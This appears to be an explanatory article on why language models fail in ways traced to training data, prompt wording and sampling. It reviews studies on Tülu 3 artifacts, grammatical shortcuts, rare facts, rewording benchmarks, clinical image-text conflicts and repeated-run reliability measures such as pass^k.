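In one of Tülu 3's math datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in its other math data. In the same dataset, 65% of the responses use a Python tool called sympy. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes invents the tool's output. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary math problems, the model's use of sympy rose by 50% and its accuracy fell, because the invented results were often wrong. The behavior persisted after a later stage of training that rewarded correct answers to math problems.

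The other test used 1,500 logic questions. The researchers rewrote them in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which have headings such as "Context:" and ask for short answers, but left out the request for a short answer. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, often just a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The comparison model, Qwen2-7B, had only minor changes in length and accuracy. The new layout therefore didn't make the questions harder for every model, so the likely cause is Tülu 3's own training.

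### Removing the suspect examples

To show that particular examples caused a failure, researchers have to retrain the model without them. Murray and colleagues did this for a failure like Haiku's. Tülu 3's training data include about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of these credit an invention to the wrong person, for example by asking when James Watt invented the airplane, and the training responses correctly deny it. After training, the model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, which he did.

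The researchers trained models with different numbers of these false-invention examples and different numbers of added examples in which the model accepts a true invention. Models denied true inventions less often when false-invention examples were removed or true-invention examples were added, but every version still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. Leaving out the rest of the push-back dataset also reduced false denials, so examples on other subjects had contributed to them.

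This failure could happen even if all 250 responses were accurate. Every question in this format had a false premise, which created a spurious correlation, and none asked about real inventions, which left a coverage gap. Removing false statements from the data would therefore not have fixed the problem.

Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part math problems with "I hope it is correct", a pattern found in more than 100,000 of its training examples. When the researchers removed the phrase from all of them, the model trained on the edited data never used it. This rules out pre-training as the source of the habit.

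The retraining experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model imitates written responses. Murray and colleagues also compared released versions of Tülu 3 from later stages, which train on preferences and rewards. Later training strengthened some of the habits they compared and weakened others, with no clear pattern. Such habits appeared in the 8-billion, 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3, so increasing the model's size did not remove them. These results make it plausible that Haiku's denials have a similar cause, but only Anthropic could check this by retraining the model.

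### Sentence patterns as clues

Grammar can also be an accidental signal, like vocabulary and layout. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models associate topics with grammatical patterns, meaning the order of verbs, nouns and other parts of speech in a sentence. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with one, seven and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples that linked pairs such as Paris and France, using a different sentence pattern for each type of fact.

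The models completed 92% to 94% of the pairs correctly with the pattern from training, but only 40% to 51% with a pattern that belonged to another type of fact. Replacing words in the original pattern with their opposites left accuracy at 90% or more. Replacing them with random words of the same grammatical type reduced it to between 13% and 24%, so the pattern alone wasn't enough.

The design made it easy for the models to rely on grammar. To avoid giving away the subject, Shaib and colleagues used vague wording, such as saying that one thing has "a fundamental association with" another. Apart from the names, the models had little but the sentence pattern to indicate whether the answer should be a country, a continent or something else. The experiment therefore shows that models use grammar as a clue when the data contain few better ones, but it can't show that they would ignore a clearly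 worded question.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in finished models, using tasks from the FlanV2 instruction dataset. When they replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B classified the sentiment of tweets correctly 85% of the time with templates that counted as familiar and 48% with the others. For GPT-4o, the figures were 69% and 36%. Some of the gap comes from how the templates were sorted, because a template counted as familiar for a given tweet if the model had already answered correctly with it. The researchers call their GPT-4o results speculative because they couldn't confirm that the model had trained on FlanV2.

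### Shortcuts despite knowing the facts

A model can also have the right facts and fail to use them. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models with one to 32 billion parameters to compare pairs of things, such as which of two rivers is longer. They also asked for each figure separately, such as the length of each river. Across the models, comparing these figures was consistently more accurate than using the models' direct answers, so the models often chose wrongly even when their own figures gave the right answer.

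The researchers then looked for other influences on the choice. They balanced the pairs so that, for example, the more famous river was the longer one half the time. They compared accuracy when each cue pointed to the right answer and when it pointed to the wrong one. The order of the names mattered most. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it chose more often. Accuracy was about 1.1 to 1.25 times as high when the more famous item was the right answer. An association between the name and words such as "longest" had a slightly smaller effect.

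A simple formula based on these cues predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own figures did. The largest models were more likely to follow their figures when the figures were accurate. Letting the Qwen3 models write out their reasoning raised accuracy by five to nine percentage points, but in many of the cases the researchers read, the model seemed to choose first and then produce figures to justify its choice.

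Lehmann and colleagues measured fame by page views and association with a separate language tool, and did not trace either cue to the models' training data. A model could learn from its data that famous things are bigger, since people write about Mount Everest because it is tall. The preference for a position in the list is harder to attribute to the data. It could come from the architecture or from post-training, and more information about rivers would not remove it.

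### Rare facts and the retraining test

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng et al., 2022) compares models' accuracy on trivia questions with how often the facts appear in open training data. For the question "Where was the poet Dante born?", for example, the paper counts the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when the count was ten and more than 55% when it was 10,000.

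The counts are rough, since in a check of 300 documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% some relevant information. Still, the connection between the two names clearly mattered, because for questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them no longer predicted accuracy.

These figures also show how far a real model can fall short of what the data allow. In the proof of the singleton-rate theorem, an ideal model remembers every fact it has seen once, but BLOOM failed on most questions with about ten relevant training documents, even though several of them probably contained the answer.

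This is only a correlation, and rare facts may also be harder or come up in more awkwardly worded questions. Kandpal and colleagues tested whether rare facts are harder by checking human accuracy on a similar set of questions, and people did best on the rarest facts. But these people had the relevant text in front of them, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how hard the facts are to remember.

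Retraining avoids this problem by changing the documents while keeping the questions the same. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus, then trained another on the same corpus without the documents they had linked to a sample of the questions. Any awkward wording or difficult subject affected both models equally. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which is much better evidence that the documents made the difference.

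The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps. The researchers acknowledge that the shorter training made the model slightly worse overall, but they examined only the questions whose documents they had deleted. A comparison with other questions would have shown how much of the drop came from the shorter training. Second, the first model already did badly on rare facts, so deleting the few documents about them changed little. The experiment shows that common facts become hard for a model when their documents are removed, but it doesn't directly show that adding documents would make rare facts easy.

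Collecting more of the same kind of text might not supply those documents. Kandpal and colleagues compared five text collections and found that the same facts tended to be rare in all of them, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

### Rare things in pictures

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu et al., 2024) found a similar pattern for images. The study covered 34 models that classify, retrieve or generate pictures, and counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, appeared in both a training picture and its caption. Each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency raised performance on it by roughly the same amount. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a rare bird adds ten percentage points of accuracy, the next ten points require 9,000 more pictures, and the ten after that require another 90,000.

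Models might do better on common concepts simply because the training data are more likely to contain near copies of those concepts' test pictures. To check this, the researchers trained models on a dataset of 200 million captioned pictures after deleting the 50 million most similar to the test pictures. The relationship between frequency and performance was the same.

This retraining rules out one rival explanation, but it is a less direct test than deleting the documents about particular facts. Rare concepts may still be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as looking more alike. To settle that, researchers would have to change only the number of pictures of a given concept.

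### Probable answers to mechanical tasks

How often text appears in the training data can matter even when a task requires no facts about the world. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that language models would be more accurate on fixed-rule tasks when the right answer was a likely piece of text, because they are trained to predict text. Decoding a shift cipher, for example, means moving each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. This is no harder when the hidden sentence is unusual, but the prediction implies that models would make more mistakes on it.

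*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested this prediction on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Its accuracy on shift ciphers was 92% when the decoded text was most probable and 47% when it was least probable. The model also tended to write more reasoning when the answers were improbable.

McCoy and colleagues then compared common and rare versions of the same task. Shifting letters by 13 places is a common cipher on the internet, while shifting them by 12 is rare. When the hidden text was highly probable, o1 did about equally well on both, but it did better on the common cipher when the text was less probable. It was almost as accurate at forming a word from the second letter of each word in a list (99.9%) as from the first (100%), but using the second letter took far more reasoning. Earlier models had much larger gaps between common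 and rare versions, so training for reasoning seems to have made models less dependent on how common a task is. The study tested only the first generation of reasoning models, and newer ones may be even less dependent on task frequency.

More examples of the rare cipher would probably improve performance on it. Errors on improbable answers are harder to attribute to a gap in the data, because any corpus of ordinary language contains few odd sentences. The training objective rewards a model for assigning high probability to ordinary sentences, which makes errors more likely when the correct answer is an odd one. This failure therefore depends on both the data and the objective.

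### Familiar wording and the separation of truth from falsehood

Unfamiliar wording might prevent a model from using its stored knowledge, or it might disrupt the knowledge itself. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* using probes, small classifiers that classify statements as true or false from a network's internal activations. They measured success by the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, which is 50% for guessing. On simple statements in their original wording, the probes of Llama 3.1 8B reached at least 96%.

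The researchers then added typing errors and stray punctuation, put sentences into the odd word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translated them. They estimated how unfamiliar the results were by their perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

perplexity = exp(average of −log p over the N tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gave each token. If it gave every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if it gave each 0.01, the perplexity is 100. As perplexity rose, the probes became worse at separating true from false. This happened even though Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements, so the decline wasn't just a matter of applying an old probe to new wording. Separation also declined at a similar rate when they kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

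This supports the idea that models store knowledge in a form tied to familiar wording, but other results make the link to training data less clear. Topics with lower perplexity, which the training data presumably cover better, were not consistently more robust. Statements about American history became hard to separate after small changes, while those about electrical engineering remained largely separable. Translation into French or Spanish barely changed perplexity but greatly weakened the separation.

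Perplexity is also only an indirect measure of how well the training data cover a statement. For OLMo, whose corpus is open, Haller and colleagues found that perplexity agreed closely with counts of short word sequences in the data. But a typing error can make a statement both less familiar and harder to read, and either could weaken the separation. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could train one model on a single wording of each fact and another on many wordings of the same facts, then test both on the same altered statements.

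## Tests that reword the same question

Researchers measure how much wording affects a trained model's answers by asking it the same question in several ways. They change the phrasing, spelling, layout or the order of the answer options without changing the meaning, then record how much accuracy changes and how many individual answers differ. These tests also work on commercial models, but they can't show by themselves why an answer changed.

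### Equal scores, different answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two wordings and gets 70 right each time:

| | Right in wording B | Wrong in wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in wording A | 55 | 15 |
| Wrong in wording A | 15 | 15 |

Accuracy is the same, but the model switched between right and wrong on 30 questions. In general,

share of flips = accuracy in A + accuracy in B − 2 × share right in both

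If a model scores 70% on both wordings, the share of questions it answers correctly in one wording but not the other could be anything from 0% to 60%. That share also leaves out questions where the model gives two different wrong answers.

Early tests mainly measured accuracy. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Sclar and colleagues that trivial format changes could move accuracy by up to 76 points. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues called for tests that use many paraphrases of an instruction instead of a single wording.

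### Typos, padding and paraphrases

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied four groups of changes to popular tests. Word-level changes include typos, extra spaces, and split or merged words. Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the text. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. Paraphrasing uses GPT-4o to rewrite the questions. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost under the most damaging change in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

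| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

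Fluent paraphrases barely lowered scores for most of the models, while damaged text lowered every model's score by at least six points. This is consistent with models performing best on text like their training data, but damaged text is also harder to read, as it was in the experiments by Haller and colleagues.

The word-level changes are also extensive, since by default each word has a 50% chance of receiving typos. A language model judged 2,400 of the prompts most at risk and found that only five had lost information needed for the answer. But human annotators agreed with this judge on only 94% of cases, so they probably thought that several percent of the prompts had lost something important. If so, part of the drop reflects questions that had become harder or impossible to answer.

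Some effects were large enough to mislead people comparing models. A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Combining two changes cut Qwen3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by up to about 45%. Written reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only a little. Its average loss from three word-level changes was 2.8 points without reasoning and 2.4 with it.

Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. They score each answer as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and split the variance into two parts:

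total variance = variance between questions + average variance between wordings of the same question

A model's brittleness score is the wording part divided by the total. In the example with 100 questions, each of the 30 questions that flipped has a variance of 0.25 and the others have none, so the wording part is 0.075. The total is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which gives a score of 36%.

By this measure, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are a poor guide to how often a user will see an answer change. A model that got 96 questions right in both wordings and the other four right in only one would score 51%, even though it flipped on 4% of questions instead of 30%. A model that guessed at random on every question would score close to 100% if researchers tried enough wordings. The score also includes any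 differences between runs of an identical prompt, because the researchers ran each prompt only once.

### Facts, mathematics and the option not to answer

Faghih and colleagues counted the changed answers directly. They tested 13 models, the newest being GPT-4.1 and the Qwen3 family, on two sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems. They used GPT-4.1 mini to write the paraphrases and two automatic checks to discard those whose meaning had changed. This left about eight paraphrases per question in GSM8K, the set of school math problems. The models answered in their own words, with settings meant to remove randomness.

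For the factual questions, other language models labelled each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In the table, "label changed" means that the label for the original wording differed from the most common label across all wordings. The last column gives the share of questions whose answers received at least two different labels.

| Model and test | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, most common label | Label changed | At least two labels |
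|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA (facts) | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K (mathematics) | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, TruthfulQA (facts) | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, SimpleQA (facts) | 1.1% | 0.6% | 21.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SimpleQA (facts) | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 1.7B's scores were equal even though many of its answers changed when the questions were reworded. Faghih and colleagues describe such changes as alternation between correct and incorrect answers, but the model can also decline to answer, and many of the changes involve that third label. On SimpleQA, the same model was right about 1% of the time, so at most 1.7 of the 21.8 percentage points of changes can have involved a right answer. In nearly all the other cases, the wording determined whether the model gave a wrong answer or declined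 to answer.

This suggests one way missing knowledge can cause prompt sensitivity. If a model has learned the answer well, a new phrasing has to overcome a strong preference for it. Otherwise, several guesses and a refusal may be almost equally probable, and a slight change of wording can change which one the model gives. GPT-4.1's results are consistent with this, since its label changed far more often on obscure facts than on school mathematics. However, the two tests also differ in other ways, including the number of possible labels.

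Llama 3.1 8B was very consistent on SimpleQA because it declined to answer about 95% of the questions, so a model can score well on consistency without being useful.

The researchers prefer a more hopeful interpretation, that the models often have the answer stored but fail to retrieve it. A model sometimes failed on the original wording but succeeded on at least one paraphrase, and counting these successes raised its accuracy by as much as 30 points. To recover these answers, the researchers had each model paraphrase the question before answering.

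The share of correct answers rose for six of the seven models tested this way, but often with many more errors. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. It would have scored much worse under a rule that deducts a point for each error. GPT-4.1's results are better evidence of hidden knowledge, because its correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% and its wrong ones only from 50.0% to 50.2%.

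### When the answer is in the prompt

Hergert and colleagues asked seven open models whether a short list contained a given item. The task supplies everything a model needs to answer, so missing facts can't explain brittleness on it. The researchers built 22 sets of four words or numbers, then varied the item, the order of the list and the wording of the question. They used 2,880 templates in English or the programming language Python, and each model answered about 8.7 million prompts.

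Accuracy ranged from 94.7% for Llama 3.2 3B to 99.9% for Qwen2.5 32B. Some errors followed changes that should not affect the answer, such as reordering the list. Llama 3.3 70B correctly said that the set "Hearts, Clubs, Spades" did not contain "East", but got the same question wrong when the list read "Hearts, Spades, Clubs". Some models did better when the list came before the item, and others when it came after. Some templates produced no errors in any of the seven models, while others produced errors in every model.

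The meaning of the words also affected the models' answers. After removing one member from a set, the researchers asked whether the set still contained it, for example whether "Hearts, Clubs, Spades" contains "Diamonds". On average, the models wrongly said yes 1.16% of the time, compared with 0.75% for an item from an unrelated set. Five of the seven models showed this difference. In the two largest, both 70-billion-parameter Llama models, wrong yes answers were very rare and slightly more common for unrelated items.

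Training data could contribute to these errors even if it is accurate and complete. The four suits of cards appear together in many texts, and a model that has learned this association may apply it even when the answer should depend only on the list. The sensitivity to order is more naturally explained by architecture, since these models process a list as a sequence. Hergert and colleagues did not retrain any model or look inside one, so they can't tell these causes apart.

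### How much the scoring explains

Many of the apparent flips may come from rigid grading, which rejects correct answers given in an unexpected form. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Molfese and colleagues in which different ways of scoring the same multiple-choice test gave results that differed by more than ten points.

Janeiro and colleagues examined a common grading method in which a program computes the probability the model gives to each option's text and counts the most probable option as the model's choice, without having the model write an answer. For the question "What carries people between floors?", with the options "a lift" and "a ladder", a model trained mainly on American text might give "a lift" a probability of 0.02, "a ladder" 0.05 and "an elevator" 0.20. The program marks the model wrong because "a ladder" is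 more probable than "a lift", even though the model gives the highest probability to "an elevator", which means the same thing as "a lift".

Their alternative, ParaEval, has another language model write up to five paraphrases of every option, right and wrong, and scores each option by its best wording:

score of an option = the highest value of log P(wording | question) among its wordings

In the example, "an elevator" now beats "a ladder" and any less probable paraphrase of it.

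To test whether this correction works, the researchers needed models that had learned the same information from differently worded text. They trained one set of models on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it. They also trained an English model on text that software had translated into Spanish and back, which changed the wording but kept most of the content. If the models in each pair learned the same information, a fair test should give them similar scores.

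| Test | Models compared | Gap, standard scoring | Gap, several wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | English and Spanish, 1B | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | English and Spanish, 8B | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | English and reworded English, 1B | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | English and reworded English, 1B | 4.4 | −1.3 |
| TriviaQA (free answers) | English and Spanish, 3B | 8.9 | 6.6 |
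| TriviaQA (free answers) | English and Spanish, 8B | 6.1 | 2.2 |

The gaps are in percentage points, and a positive number means the model trained on the original English did better. In all the English–Spanish comparisons on multiple-choice tests, the remaining gap was about half a point or less. On TriviaQA, where the program compares a written answer with a list of accepted ones, more of the gap remained even though the researchers also changed the prompt format. When language models graded the answers instead, every gap on that test fell below two points.

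This result supports the measurement objection, but it also supports part of the data explanation. Two English models trained on nearly the same content in different words scored differently on a test written in one wording. The training data therefore caused some of the difference, by making certain phrases more familiar. The other rewording studies did not control the models' training data.

ParaEval has a narrower purpose than a test of prompt sensitivity. It rewords the answers but not the question, so it can't measure how often a model's answer would change when a user rephrases a question. It also uses only the best wording of each option, so by design it leaves out how much scores vary between wordings. Janeiro and colleagues show that a low score doesn't necessarily mean a model lacks knowledge, but they don't show that models answer consistently when the wording changes.

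The other studies give better evidence of how many flips remain when answers are graded fairly. Faghih and colleagues had four language models grade the factual answers and accepted a label only when at least three agreed, including the two strongest. These graders could recognise a right answer in many forms, so rigid matching can't explain why GPT-4.1's label changed on 13.9% of SimpleQA questions. Rigid matching also explains little of the set-membership result. Hergert and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if their program couldn't find a clear yes or no, but this happened in only 0.14% of cases and accounted for about a tenth of all errors.

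Faulty paraphrases are a more serious problem for the mathematics results. On GSM8K, human annotators agreed with the automatic meaning check on only 92.4% of the pairs. If most of the disagreements were over paraphrases that changed the meaning, nearly half of all sets of eight would contain at least one. Such paraphrases could explain the accuracy figures. GPT-4.1's average accuracy over all wordings was 4.3 points below its accuracy on the original, but the accuracy of a majority vote, which can outweigh one bad paraphrase, was only 0.4 points below.

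Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test using only paraphrases that GPT-5 had also approved. The share of questions whose label changed fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini, but stayed at about 13% for GPT-3.5. On school mathematics, flawed paraphrases may therefore account for a third to a half of the small instability in the two stronger models, but almost none of the much larger instability in GPT-3.5.

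### Whether stronger models are steadier

In the same study, larger Qwen3 models were clearly more consistent on mathematics. The label changed on 17.7% of GSM8K questions for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and on 4.1% for the largest, with 32 billion. Letting the models reason at length improved both accuracy and consistency. In *Brittlebench*, a model's strength predicted its robustness less reliably. Both commercial models handled padding much better than the open ones, but GPT-5's performance fell more on paraphrases than any other model's. Its minimal reasoning setting may have contributed to this.

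A larger difference appears in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, a 2026 study by Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues. They showed eight models chest X-rays with accompanying clinical text and asked whether the patient had an abnormality. Each model received the task as a plain question, a role-play instruction, a formal consultation request and a checklist. The researchers measured agreement between the four versions with Fleiss' kappa:

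kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If a model's answers are split evenly between yes and no, chance agreement is 50%, so a kappa of 0.95 means that its answers to two versions of a question agree about 97% of the time, while a kappa of 0.05 means they agree about 52% of the time.

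| Model | Kappa, prompts with older reports added | Kappa, prompts with image or text swapped or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.964 | 0.762 |
| GPT-5 | 0.947 | 0.753 |
| Qwen-2 VL | 0.794 | 0.802 |
| MedGemma | 0.671 | 0.654 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.276 | 0.551 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.232 | 0.391 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.240 | 0.046 |

The two experiments used different inputs and templates, so the numbers are comparable only within a column. In both, the two commercial models were among the steadiest, and the weakest open models were close to unusable. Qwen-2 VL, an open model with seven billion parameters, was slightly steadier than either commercial model when image and text conflicted or one of them was missing. Restrepo and colleagues could not switch off GPT-5's random sampling, so some of the disagreement among its answers may have come from sampling rather than wording.

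Despite its medical training, MedGemma was less consistent than the general-purpose Qwen-2 VL. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) tested five older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on 100 medical exam questions per condition. The rate of valid responses fell from 98–99% to 93–95% after changes in sentence structure. Alkaeed warns that minor changes of phrasing can produce harmful medical advice, but these measurements don't establish that.

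Alkaeed defines this figure as the share of valid responses but calls it accuracy in his conclusion. One of his examples also counts a wrong diagnosis as a failure, so it is unclear how many answers became medically wrong. Some of his substitutions, such as "stethoscope" for "auscultation" (listening to the body), change the meaning, so a model that responds differently to them isn't necessarily brittle.

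### When the answer should change

A model that gives the same answer to every version of a prompt may be ignoring something important. Researchers can test for this by changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes. Restrepo and colleagues replaced a patient's X-ray with one that had the opposite diagnosis and left the text unchanged. They still scored answers against the original diagnosis, so a model that followed the new image would have lost accuracy.

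GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were both 83% accurate before the researchers swapped the X-ray and 82% accurate afterwards. When the researchers instead kept the X-ray and replaced the text with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis, accuracy fell to 18% for GPT-5 and 17% for Gemini 3 Pro. In both experiments, the models' answers matched the text about 82% or 83% of the time, whatever the image showed.

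GPT-5 was right 83% of the time with the text alone, the same as with both the text and the X-ray, and 67% of the time with the X-ray alone. The X-ray therefore did not improve its accuracy on ordinary cases. Relying on the text can be reasonable when it agrees with the image, but it is risky when the text is wrong or belongs to another patient, and an ordinary test would not reveal that risk.

The same models were good at ignoring irrelevant reports. Adding five older reports to the prompt, such as a knee X-ray or a brain scan, lowered GPT-5's accuracy only from 86% to 84%, while LLaVA 1.5's fell from 79% to 66%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro thus correctly kept their answers when the wording or the irrelevant history changed, but they also kept them when the most important evidence changed.

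Restrepo and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this preference for text to training data that is mostly text and to pre-training objectives. If text and image nearly always agree in the training examples, a rule that follows the text fits them as well as one that checks the image, which would make this a case of underspecification. The researchers did not test that explanation by retraining a model. Telling the models to prioritize the image over the text made no meaningful difference.

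## Tests that repeat the same task

If a model's answer changes after a prompt is reworded, it is hard to tell what the change means without knowing how often the answer varies when the wording stays the same. Researchers can measure this variation by repeating an identical prompt. Since the input doesn't change, a distribution shift can't explain differences between runs.

### Why identical prompts give different answers

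Much of the variation is deliberate, because the software draws tokens at random. Operators control this randomness with a setting called temperature, T. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, which raises the chance that two runs draw the same token from 54% to 83%. A temperature of zero means greedy decoding.

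Even at temperature zero, answers from commercial services vary, because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding wipes out the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

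In a 2025 analysis quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab concluded that a language model's output varies between identical requests mainly because servers process requests from many users together, in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it can change how the software splits up long sums. Users can't see this traffic, so the variation looks random to them. It occurs on other kinds of processor as well as graphics chips. The company rejected the common explanation that graphics chips carry out many additions at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. When a language model computes its next token, there is usually no addition whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

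Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. All the outputs matched once the software did its arithmetic the same way for every batch size, which added about 34% overhead. Morph sells code-editing models, so it has an interest in the problem. Outputs also count as different if they differ by one harmless word, so the figure is a poor measure of how often the substance of an answer changes.

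Training data affect how much random sampling and batching change a model's answers, though neither is a fault in the data. Rounding differences from batching matter only when two tokens are nearly tied, and sampling has little effect when one answer is much more likely than the rest. If a model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.99, two runs agree 98% of the time, compared with 50% if the answers are equally likely. Missing facts and random label noise bring competing answers closer in probability. A badly drafted lease can do the same, however good the training data are, because the right answer to a tenant's question may be unclear.

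### Right once and right every time

Researchers use two measures to summarise repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and pass^k is the chance that all k are right. If a model solves a task with probability p, independently on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ  and  pass^k = pᵏ

A model that is wrong once in 200 attempts has p = 0.995. With k = 16, its pass^k is 0.995¹⁶, or about 92%, so it would make at least one mistake in about one of every 13 sets of 16 attempts.

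For a set of tasks, the result also depends on how the errors are spread. All four models in this table have an average accuracy of 99.5%.

| Where the errors occur | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, 0.5% of the time | 100.0% | 92.3% |
| One task in 20, 10% of the time | 100.0% | 95.9% |
| One task in 100, half the time | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| One task in 200, every time | 99.5% | 99.5% |

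For a given average accuracy, pass^k is lowest when errors are spread evenly across tasks and rises as they cluster on fewer tasks. Clustered errors are also easier to manage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* points out that people can take over a fixed set of tasks that an agent always fails, but can't do this when failures are unpredictable.

The pattern of errors across attempts also suggests their cause. A model that gets a question wrong in all 16 attempts has probably learned the wrong answer or can't process the input properly. If it is right in nine attempts and wrong in seven, it gives the right answer considerable probability, and the randomness in each run determines whether it produces that answer.

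### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google released a test of this kind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 easy prompts in families of four. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. The researchers collected six answers to each prompt, without web search or code.

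The strict score, family pass^4, requires four correct attempts at each of the four prompts, or 16 correct answers. The usual way to estimate pass^4 from six answers to a prompt is to find the share of the 15 possible sets of four that have no errors. If one of the six answers is wrong, five of the 15 sets have no errors, so the prompt scores one third.

The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of single prompts correctly. All five scored 100% on the lenient measure, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. On the strict measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first. The weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%. With only 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so small differences in rank mean little.

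GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of individual answers right. If its errors had been independent and evenly spread, it would have got all 16 answers right in only 70% of families, so the errors must have been heavily clustered. If nearly all the errors fell in the 7.6% of families it lost, it got about 29% of the answers in those families wrong, or four to five out of 16.

Two models can both be wrong 25% of the time within a family of four variants, but for different reasons. One always fails the same variant and solves the other three, so it is consistent from run to run but brittle when the objects or layout change. The other fails each variant a quarter of the time, so it is inconsistent even on identical prompts. The strict family score combines these two problems, so the gap between the strict and lenient scores doesn't measure run-to-run consistency alone.

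About 73% of all wrong answers came from visual perception. In Faisal's breakdown, misjudged positions, directions or paths account for 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects for 23%. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with vision than with text and symbolic tasks. One likely reason is that reasoning can only use what the network has already extracted from the picture. If the network didn't detect the steam above one mug, more reasoning about the number of mugs won't help. The scores fit two explanations for why the network might miss such details. Few training captions may describe them, which would be a coverage gap, or the part of the model that processes images may lose them.

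### How the selection of questions affects the scores

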